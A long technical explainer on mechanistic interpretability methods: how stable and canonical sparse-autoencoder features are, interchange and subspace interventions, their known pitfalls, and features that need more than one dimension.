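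Only 42% of latents had a match in another run, and only 30% did in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama-3-8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight. The dictionaries therefore seem to contain some latents that appear in almost every run and others that seldom recur. Frequently active latents tended to recur more than rarely active ones, although some unmatched latents were also active often.

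Unmatched latents aren't always meaningless. One was described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 on detection, although the latent's closest available partner had a cosine of only 0.10 with it. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, however, and shared latents were easier to describe on average. The other dictionary can also still represent the information in an unmatched latent. If it spreads the latent's direction evenly over three perpendicular latents, each has a cosine of 0.58 with that direction, which is below the matching threshold.

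The overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. TopK was therefore the less stable design in real networks. It was the most accurate design that Korznikov and colleagues tested on the artificial data, but they didn't test L1 dictionaries there. Stability and accuracy are separate properties, since the spurious latent for "dog of another breed" arose from the training objective and could easily appear with every seed.

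A shared seed can also inflate agreement between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of them are weaker evidence than similar latents from independent runs.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its variables. In one case, a dictionary had a single latent for base64 text (data written as ordinary characters), while a larger dictionary had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting. If features kept splitting indefinitely as dictionaries grew, no dictionary size would give the correct list of variables.

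Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary finds a unique and complete list of parts that can't be divided further, which they called canonical units. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and copied latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the copied latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already had.

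Both kinds of latent appeared. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and on texts where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error increased twice as much as the larger one's. Splitting therefore can't account for all the new latents, since some capture information that the smaller dictionary missed.

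Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes has six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, reconstructs every shape just as well with only one active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

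Absorption produces an exact tie in reconstruction too. Suppose quoted speech has the direction $q$, and questions inside quotations add a further direction $h$. A dictionary can use latents for $q$ and $h$, both active on a quoted question. It can also use latents for $q$ and $q + h$, with only the second active there:

$$1 \cdot q + 1 \cdot h = 0 \cdot q + 1 \cdot (q + h)$$

The second version is sparser, but its "quoted speech" latent is off on every quoted question. The same exceptions would appear each time the latent's description was tested on a new set of texts. The reconstruction error would be the same whether the researcher counted those exceptions as part of the variable or as a fault of the dictionary.

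To see whether larger dictionaries contain combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions of one with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent out of five candidates 73% of the time (chance was 20%). The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

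The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes them unexplained. Absorption could also have caused the result. If the network had its own Einstein feature, an SAE might mix the directions for scientists and famous people into its Einstein latent, because those features are always present when the Einstein feature is. The latent would then break down into parts even though the network's feature didn't. The result is good evidence that many latents are mixtures, but weaker evidence that the network has no feature as specific as Einstein.

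### What the theorems require

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out mathematically when an SAE can recover the true features. They assume that the features are independent, equally frequent and never negative, and that features with overlapping directions always reduce one another's readings. Their SAE has no offsets or penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode.

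In one of their examples, two features share a dimension with opposite signs, like quotation and code, and a third has its own dimension. If quotation has strength 1.0, code 0.8 and the third feature 0.5, the activation is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the shared dimension and 0.5 in the other. The optimal SAE returns 0.2 for quotation, 0 for code and 0.5 for the third feature. It reconstructs the activation exactly and has every direction correct, but it gives quotation a fifth of its true strength and misses code. No decoder could do better from this activation alone, because quotation at 0.2 and code at 0 would produce the same activation.

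Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the features exactly as the probability of each being absent approaches 1, and that this solution is unique if it has as many latents as there are features. The proof works because almost every input then has at most one active feature. Data can fall far short of this condition even when each feature is rare. In the equal-rate data of Korznikov and colleagues, each feature was absent 99.4% of the time, yet about 20 were active at once. TopK still found nearly all of the feature directions, so they can be found without extreme sparsity, although the values may remain wrong. Cui and colleagues also propose giving less weight to dimensions that mix more features, and report that this made latents easier to interpret.

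Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, published in October, begin earlier, with the training of the network. They assume that some hidden variables $z$ determine the probability of each label through a linear map followed by a softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities. They also assume that the input preserves all the information in $z$ and that training finds the best possible classifier. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of its activation that affects the labels must then be linear:

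$$h(z) = Az$$

The best encoder is generally nonlinear when a network has fewer dimensions than are relevant. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight relevant dimensions and networks of 2 to 10 dimensions. A nonlinear encoder beat a linear one in networks with fewer than eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect in networks with eight or more.

The matrix $A$ can still rotate and mix the variables. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions that prevent this. In the first, the hidden variables and activations are non-negative, the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, and its activations are as small as possible. With some further assumptions about the labels, each neuron then represents one variable. In the second, at most $k$ variables are active and the spark condition holds, so the activation uniquely determines their values once $A$ is known.

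A researcher studying a real network doesn't know $A$. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse method trained on the true values recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which did not have those values, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and did noticeably worse when more were active. These results only partly support their claim that the theory explains the success of SAEs. The linear result also applies to the layer from which the network computes its labels, whereas researchers usually apply SAEs to earlier layers.

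Zhou and Klindt also tested real systems. If interpretable neurons represent the true variables, they should have close counterparts in other networks. This held for all twelve comparisons between four vision models and, more weakly, for language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. The positive results have other possible explanations, since neurons that respond to common, simple properties may be both easier to interpret and easier to match.

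### Does instability refute a variable?

Because SAEs trained with different random seeds differ, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. On this view, "blue square" and "blue" plus "square" are descriptions at different levels, and asking which is correct may be a mistake.

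Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make the strongest opposing case so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which also appeared in October 2026. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, that sparse combinations of features can be recovered reliably, and that every set of $K$ features occurs together with strengths that vary freely. They prove that, under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features must use at least $2K$ active latents on some input.

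This theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because each colour and shape is either fully present or absent. If blueness and squareness varied in strength independently, one "blue square" latent could not fit both a faintly blue square and a vividly blue one. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether features in real networks vary in strength independently.

Peng and colleagues attribute instability to the limited size of dictionaries. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. A version of the proof for hierarchies implies that a broad feature lost through splitting should return in a still larger dictionary, alongside its more specific versions.

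Researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. In hierarchies of geography, species and word prefixes, one of the two largest SAEs had the highest recovery at each level, though some broad features disappeared and returned as SAE size increased.

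These results conflict less with the seed experiments than the opposing conclusions suggest. Paulo and Belrose also found that common latents recur most, and the 42% of 32,768 latents that were shared is nearly 13,800, more than a dictionary of 8,192 could hold. The number of shared latents can therefore grow with dictionary size while the proportion falls. However, the theory assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error and uses a suitable number of active latents. On the artificial data with equal rates, three of the four designs fell well short of perfect reconstruction, even though it was possible. Vectors for whole texts may also behave differently from the activations inside a language model.

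A posited variable can fail to recur for several reasons. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for quoted speech and another doesn't. If copying the latent into the second dictionary lowers its error on quotations, the second dictionary was incomplete, so the latent's absence there doesn't count against the variable. If the error rises, and a few of the second dictionary's latents together predict when the copied one is active, both dictionaries contain the information at different levels of detail. If the latent neither lowers the error nor corresponds to anything in the second dictionary, it may well be an artefact of the run that produced it.

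The middle case matters most for the dispute. It is compatible with the claim that activations carry information about quotation, but it undermines the claim that the network stores quotation as a single unit. Treating the level of description as a choice therefore means keeping the variable but giving up the second claim. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, which is much harder to justify if only groups of latents are meaningful.

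Two sets of variables can fit every activation and still imply different effects when one variable changes and the rest stay fixed. In the rotated example, raising "formality" alone moves the activation along (2, 0), while raising "formal and technical" alone moves it along (1.41, 0.71). If the rest of the network responds differently to those two changes, an intervention may reveal a difference that can't be found by observing activations.

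## Testing whether the network uses the variable

Later layers may not use quotation status even if a researcher can read it from the activations on every new text. To find out, the researcher has to change the variable's value during the forward pass and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing, setting and exchanging a value

If $v$ has length 1 and the variable's current value is $u$, replacing it with a new value $u'$ gives

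$$x' = x + (u' - u)\,v$$

The main interventions differ only in where $u'$ comes from.

In ablation, the researcher removes the variable by setting $u'$ to zero, to its average, or to its value on a random input. If the output changes, the network probably needed the variable for that task. Setting $u'$ to zero can mislead, though. If the value is 5 in narration and 9 inside quotations, zero never occurs on real text, so it might disrupt the network even if no later layer distinguishes 5 from 9. The average is safer. It would be 5.4 if a tenth of tokens were inside quotations. Ablation can also remove too little. If $v$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that later layers read, those layers still read $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the variable.

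In steering, the researcher chooses the new value or adds a fixed amount of $v$. For example, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction for each of 17 chapters of an international classification of diseases, then adds the matching direction while a model chooses the chapter for a case. This helped on held-out cases in all 11 models, while random directions of the same length had far less effect. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but the network might never use it that way on its own. This is a particular concern with large pushes, such as adding 40 units to a variable that normally changes by 4.

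In an interchange intervention, $u'$ is the value the network computed for a different text. This means that $u'$ is a value that occurs naturally, and that the researcher can predict both whether the output will change and what it should become.

### An interchange test for quoted speech

Interchange tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present in a general form. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple algorithm and checks whether changing a variable inside the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. For quoted speech, the algorithm could be that an opening mark switches $u$ on, and that a closing mark follows the end of a speech while $u$ is on. The test then goes as follows:

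1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in quotation status. The base might be *The captain said that the boat leaves at six.* and the source *The captain said, "The boat leaves at six.*, without its closing mark.
2. Use the algorithm to write down the expected output for each pair. If the base receives the source's value of $u$, the next token should be a closing mark.
3. Fit $v$ and choose the layer, the token positions and the measure of success on one set of pairs. Then freeze them and use pairs from other documents for the test.
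4. Run the network on both texts and record $u$ for each. Run the base again with the source's value in place of its own, leaving the rest of the activation alone.
5. Count the share of held-out pairs that give the expected output, which is the interchange intervention accuracy. Then exchange values in the other direction, which should make the closing mark disappear.
6. Repeat the test with a control direction.

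The two members of each pair need to differ in quotation status, because an exchange between two quotations should change nothing. If half of the pairs consisted of two quotations, an intervention with no effect would score 50%.

For a variable posited from the residual, $u$ should be the projection of the residual, not the whole activation, on $v$. Otherwise, the exchange would also move part of any latent whose direction overlaps $v$. A latent with a value of 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with $v$ would contribute 2 units, half as much as quoted speech does.

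*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) gives a formula for a suitable control direction. It starts with a random vector $r$, removes the part along $v$ and rescales the rest to length 1:

$$g = \frac{r - (r^\top v)\,v}{\|r - (r^\top v)\,v\|}$$

The researcher then moves the base along $g$ by the same distance as in the real exchange. Exchanging the two texts' values along $g$ would be too weak a control because it would usually move the base much less. If the texts' activations are 10 units apart in 2,304 dimensions, they typically differ by only about 0.2 along a random direction, compared with 4 along the quotation direction.

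### Learning which subspace to exchange

So far, the researcher has chosen $v$ by studying activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which part of the activation to exchange. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, DAS learns a rotation $R$ of the activation and assigns the variable to $k$ of the rotated coordinates. With $P$ for the matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero, the exchange is

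$$x_b' = R^\top\big(P\,R\,x_s + (I-P)\,R\,x_b\big)$$

where $x_b$ and $x_s$ are the activations of the base and the source. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the exchange produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. With $k = 1$, this reduces to exchanging the value along one direction.

DAS can find a variable spread over many neurons, even if no dictionary contains it. But because DAS searches for an exchange that works, success on the training pairs is weak evidence that the network uses the variable. A single direction in 2,304 dimensions has 2,303 adjustable numbers, so it can easily fit a few hundred pairs by chance. Testing on held-out pairs can detect this overfitting, but it can miss other false variables.

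### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that exchanging activations in a subspace can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use that subspace to carry the variable. This can happen when the subspace combines a direction that tracks the variable but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive.

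Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 4 inside quotations and 0 elsewhere, but no later layer reads it, and the network tracks quotations in some other way. The second coordinate is 0 on every text in the study, but raising it would make the network predict a closing mark. DAS could choose the direction (0.71, 0.71), along which the source (4, 0) has a value of 2.83 and the base (0, 0) has a value of 0. Replacing the base's value with the source's turns the base into (2, 2). Its second coordinate is now 2, so the network predicts a closing mark, as the researcher expected.

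Exchanging the coordinates separately would reveal the mistake. Exchanging the first alone gives (4, 0), which has no effect on the output, and exchanging the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Testing on new quotations wouldn't reveal it, because the first coordinate tracks quotation on those too and the second is still 0. A researcher can also compare the activation after the original exchange with real ones, since a second coordinate of 2 never occurs naturally. Makelov and colleagues conclude only that subspace exchanges need additional evidence of this sort, not that they are useless.

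*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear methods can imitate a posited variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one task, a method that allowed a further linear map as well as a rotation could find a false pathway from a subject's gender to whether its verb was singular or plural. Methods limited to rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to find meaningful variables on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

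### Alignments that do the network's work

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function can replace the rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

The main assumptions are that different inputs have different activations and that each output can be produced by some activation at the chosen layer. A flexible enough function can then identify the input from its activation and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After that value is exchanged, the function's inverse only has to return some activation that makes the network produce the expected output. The function has computed the variable's value itself, and the network may not have had such a variable.

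In experiments, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, using the task described earlier, in which a model completes a sentence with the name that appears only once. They also found near-perfect alignments for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. When they reproduced earlier DAS experiments, the first layer was the easiest to align with the algorithm, but that pattern disappeared when they used more powerful functions.

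One reply is to limit which functions are allowed. Sutter and colleagues say their result doesn't apply if only linear functions are allowed, but this limit assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found the assumption plausible, because later layers can easily use information that a linear function can extract. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences did so. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking further limits from linguistic theory, so that they are explicit and can be refuted.

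Researchers can also judge an alignment by comparing the simplest function that works on the trained network with the simplest that works on random ones. This is more informative than reporting the best accuracy on either, because Sutter and colleagues found that the functions needed for perfect accuracy became simpler during training. If a rotation of one dimension works only on the trained network, training probably made the variable easier to exchange.

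The test pairs can also differ from the training pairs in form, subject and what the network has to do with the variable. Shifting activations along a direction fitted to predict closing marks should also change the answer to "Is someone speaking here?" Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) used tests of this kind in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They recorded the network's state before revealing its task, such as comparing two relations or updating a value in a program. For each of three families of tasks, they fitted a compact code on 16 operations and kept four for testing. They then moved codes between texts, with controls matched for size and position. Blocking the routes through which they proposed the codes acted removed 75% of the intended effect, compared with 15% for matched control routes.

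They also tried the method on 16 small networks with known wiring. It identified 14 correctly, but falsely detected a shared code in one of the 12 networks that had none. This false positive rate of 8.3% is above their 5% limit, although a method with a true rate of 5% would make at least one such error in 12 networks about 46% of the time.

Testing on unfamiliar pairs can't completely settle whether the network uses the variable. A commenter on the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* (2026) points out that two networks can agree on every tested input while an algorithm describes only one of them correctly on the next input. No finite test could rule that out without some assumption about how networks generalise. Still, a rotation that works on new tasks is much less likely to do so by coincidence than a flexible function that works on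 more of the same sentences.

### Why variance is a poor guide to use

The high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues found barely affected the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, reports the opposite case, in which a small part of a concept's representation had most of the effect.

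Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, on average over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives one direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the vector for *rugby* makes the model more likely, on average, to output "rugby" now or later. The J-space is the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, with non-negative weights.

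One study computed a vector for each concept by averaging activations from requests to talk about it and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. It then split each concept vector into a part made from 16 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

In the exchange test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers replaced the item it had chosen with another, such as soccer with rugby. Exchanging only the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainders did so in 5%, and exchanging the J-lens vectors themselves did so in 88%. Because an item in fifth place counted as a success, these rates don't measure how often the model's answer changed.

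The comparison also used changes of equal size. The J-space part, with 6.5% of the variance, has about a quarter of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%, so rescaling enlarged the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The result therefore shows that the J-space directions have more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. The method also partly guarantees this result, because J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on the model's output.

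A test of reasoning gives stronger evidence, because the exchanged concept appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*, the model has to identify a spider. Exchanging the values along the J-lens vectors for *spider* and *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also estimated the directions of these intermediate concepts from average activations, without using J-lens vectors, and again split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, exchanging the J-space parts, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, produced the new concept's answer 61% of the time. Exchanging the remainders produced it 28% of the time. When the researchers exchanged the remainders but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems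 to pass through the J-space in later layers.

Exchanging the vector for an intermediate concept, such as *spider*, took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the vector for an answer, such as *8*, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. It is evidence against the alternative explanation that the vector for *spider* already contains some of the vector for *8*, so that exchanging it changes the answer directly.

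The same study shows that whether a network uses a variable can depend on the task. The model read passages in Spanish, and the word *Spanish* was readable from the J-space whatever the task. After the researchers replaced *Spanish* with *French* there, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, presumably using some other representation of the language. Testing only continuations would have suggested that the network didn't use the variable at all, while testing only questions would have given no sign that it had another representation.

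Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the original Claude models, because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, partially replicated them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda describes the replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He considers the core claims replicated, but the exchanges had mixed results. In tests on naming an item, they had a weak positive effect. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are related. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or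 a weaker model.

No published replication repeats the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder, so the 59% and 5% still come from one group's work on its own models. Steering with J-lens vectors has broader support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested it on 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The predicted effects on all the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured effects, versus at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled. Neuronpedia (2026), which offers J-lens tools for open models, found that exchanges in smaller models easily had too strong an effect unless users applied them at fewer layers.

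### The effect of the residual itself

The choice of control direction also settled the dispute over whether SAE errors are "pathological". The damage that Gurnee reported in 2024, described earlier, was unusual compared with the damage from random directions, but not compared with the damage from the direction between two real activations.

A simple example shows how both results can be right. Suppose later layers respond to only 100 of the 2,304 dimensions. A random direction has about 4% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. If real activations vary mainly in the dimensions that matter, an SAE error and the difference between two real activations might each have 50% of their squared length there. The error would then do far more damage than a random displacement of the same size, but no more than an ordinary change from one text to another. It could still alter the model's output,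 because an ordinary change between texts can do so.

The random control in the interchange test has the same weakness. A stricter control is to take the difference between the activations of two texts that are both inside or both outside a quotation, remove its component along $v$, and move the activation in the remaining direction by the same distance as in the real exchange. If this produces as many closing marks as the real exchange, the effect may have had nothing to do with quotation.

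A researcher can test whether a posited variable accounts for some of the performance lost by omitting the residual by replacing the activations with their reconstruction and then adding back only $u\,v$. Suppose the replacement raises the prediction loss from 2.50 to 2.80, and adding back the quoted-speech term lowers it to 2.74. The variable has recovered 20% of the lost performance, although it accounts for only 7% of the residual variance. Engels and colleagues found that two broad components of the residual reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so 20% would suggest that quotation matters more for its size than most of the residual. The right comparison would be with other pieces of the residual that have the same variance.

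### When a backup hides the variable

An ablation can fail even though the network uses the variable. Suppose a network stores quotation status twice, as A and B, and predicts a closing mark if either is on:

| Text and intervention | A | B | Closing mark predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narration, no change | Off | Off | No |
| Narration, A switched on | On | Off | Yes |
| Quotation, no change | On | On | Yes |
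| Quotation, A switched off | Off | On | Yes |
| Quotation, both switched off | Off | Off | No |

Removing either A or B alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither. Exchanging values in both directions gives a clue, because A can switch the closing mark on in narration but can't switch it off in a quotation. The dormant pathway could produce the same pattern, so the researcher would still have to find B and remove both. Finding B by testing every pair is impractical, since a dictionary of 73,728 latents has about 2.7 billion pairs.

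In a transformer, attention can easily provide a backup for $u$. If the researcher changes $u$ at one layer and token, a later layer can attend to the opening quotation mark and recompute the quotation status. Changing $u$ at every token and over several layers makes this harder, but also increases the risk of pushing the activations outside their normal range.

Sometimes the backup becomes active only after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, called this compensation the hydra effect. A researcher can test for it by removing A while holding the later components at their values from the original run. If the closing mark now disappears, those components had been making up for the loss of A. If it remains, a backup such as B may have been active all along, or the network may not use A for this task.

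## When no single variable accounts for the structure

The one-variable model, $e = u\,v + \varepsilon$, can fail even when the residual has plenty of structure. Researchers often call such structure "distributed", but the word covers four different situations:

| Situation | Example | What accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| One variable is spread over many neurons | Quoted speech raises every entry of the activation slightly | One direction that isn't aligned with any neuron |
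| Several variables share dimensions | Quotation raises a coordinate and code lowers it | Several variables and a nonlinear reader |
| One feature needs two or more dimensions | The days of the week lie around a circle | A plane or a larger subspace |
| The structure depends on neighbouring positions | A value persists from one token to the next | A model that reads several tokens together |

The first case is consistent with the one-variable model. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction of length 1 with equal entries has 1/48 in each entry. If quoted speech adds 4 units along that direction, each neuron changes by only 0.083, so a researcher who checks neurons one at a time will find a faint effect everywhere. Projecting the activation onto the direction recovers the full 4 units. Shi and colleagues give a similar example in which two features start on separate neurons. Rotating the axes by 45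 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions stay perpendicular, and rotating back puts each feature on its own neuron again.

### Two features on one line

The second case is harder. In the earlier example, quotation and code are each present independently with probability $p$ and share one dimension with opposite signs, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. No linear reader can explain more than half of the variance in quotation, because the best one has

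$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

whatever $p$ is. A ReLU reader, which replaces negative values of $h$ with zero, reaches about 0.99 if each feature is present on 1% of inputs.

All the variance in this example lies along one direction, so the covariances between entries have rank one. The tetrad test would therefore pass and suggest a single variable when there are two.

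A single variable that can be positive or negative would look much like two features sharing a line in opposite directions, and a sparse autoencoder would represent it with two opposed latents. How often the latents are active helps distinguish the two cases. Two rare features can share a line with little loss, but the ReLU reader's $R^2$ falls to 0.89 if each feature is present on 10% of inputs and to 0 at 50%. Some of the opposed pairs in Gemma 2 mentioned earlier consist of dense latents, active on 10–50% of tokens. Two independent features that common would often cancel each other, so a dense pair is more likely to be one signed variable. Two common features that never occur together could share the line without any loss, but a signed variable would describe them just as well.

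More features can share a plane in the same way. Shi and colleagues place three non-negative features at 120 degrees to one another. When only one occurs, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. If all three occur at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from all three being absent.

### Sharing a direction by size

Variables can even share both a direction and a sign. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time into a single state vector. They trained GRUs of six sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

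The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and used its scale to mark the symbol's position. Suppose the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and that A and B have the directions $a$ and $b$. The sequence A, B, A becomes $1.01a + 0.1b$. The largest part is A, so the network outputs A first. It then removes $1a$, which leaves $0.1b + 0.01a$, so B comes next and the second A comes last. The researchers call this an onion representation. No linear subspace holds the first token alone, because the third uses the same direction.

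To test the idea, they edited the state so as to change one stored token, then checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They fitted three kinds of edit on training sequences and tested them on separate ones:

| Edit | 48 entries | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
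| A symbol's direction, scaled for its position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last row alone would not establish an onion code, because the scaled edit also works on large networks that do have a linear subspace for each position. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that linear edits fail there. Small size alone doesn't explain these failures, because the linear method succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input.

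Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could arise in transformers, but they didn't test any. An onion code also suits only tasks where the network reads items back in a fixed order, so it would be a poor way to store something like quotation status, which the network may need at any moment.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week illustrate the third case. Put them at equal steps around a circle of radius 1 and suppose that each is equally common. The total variance is 1. A single direction at angle $\varphi$ captures

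$$\frac17 \sum_{d=0}^{6} \cos^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi d}{7} - \varphi\right) = \frac12$$

for every $\varphi$, so no direction does better than half. Along the axis through Monday, the values are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A researcher who posited this one variable might describe it as closeness to Monday. The description would hold on new texts, but a fresh fit could just as easily return closeness to Thursday, because every axis explains the same amount.

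Seven latents, one for each day, capture all of the variance with only one active at a time. But their values don't show the order of the days. Each day is coded as a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so Wednesday's code is no closer to Thursday's than to Sunday's. The order appears only in the latents' directions, which have a cosine of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart.

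### Testing for a feature that needs a plane

Two unrelated features can also fill a plane, so finding two dimensions doesn't show that they form a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell the difference in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be independent, as latitude and longitude might be. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which some of its values lie in fewer dimensions and never overlap with the rest. Their example of a mixture is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, where only one breed applies at a time.

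Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, that is, how much one part reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\right)$$

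Here $f$ is the feature's value, $v$ and $c$ set the line, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. An irreducible two-dimensional feature should have high mutual information and a low mixture index. For seven exact points on a circle, one for each day of the week, the mutual information is at least 1.95 bits at every rotation, and no band covers more than two days, so the mixture index is 2/7. Under the literal definition, though, seven isolated points are a mixture, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. Whether the weekday feature is strictly irreducible therefore depends on whether it also takes values between those points.

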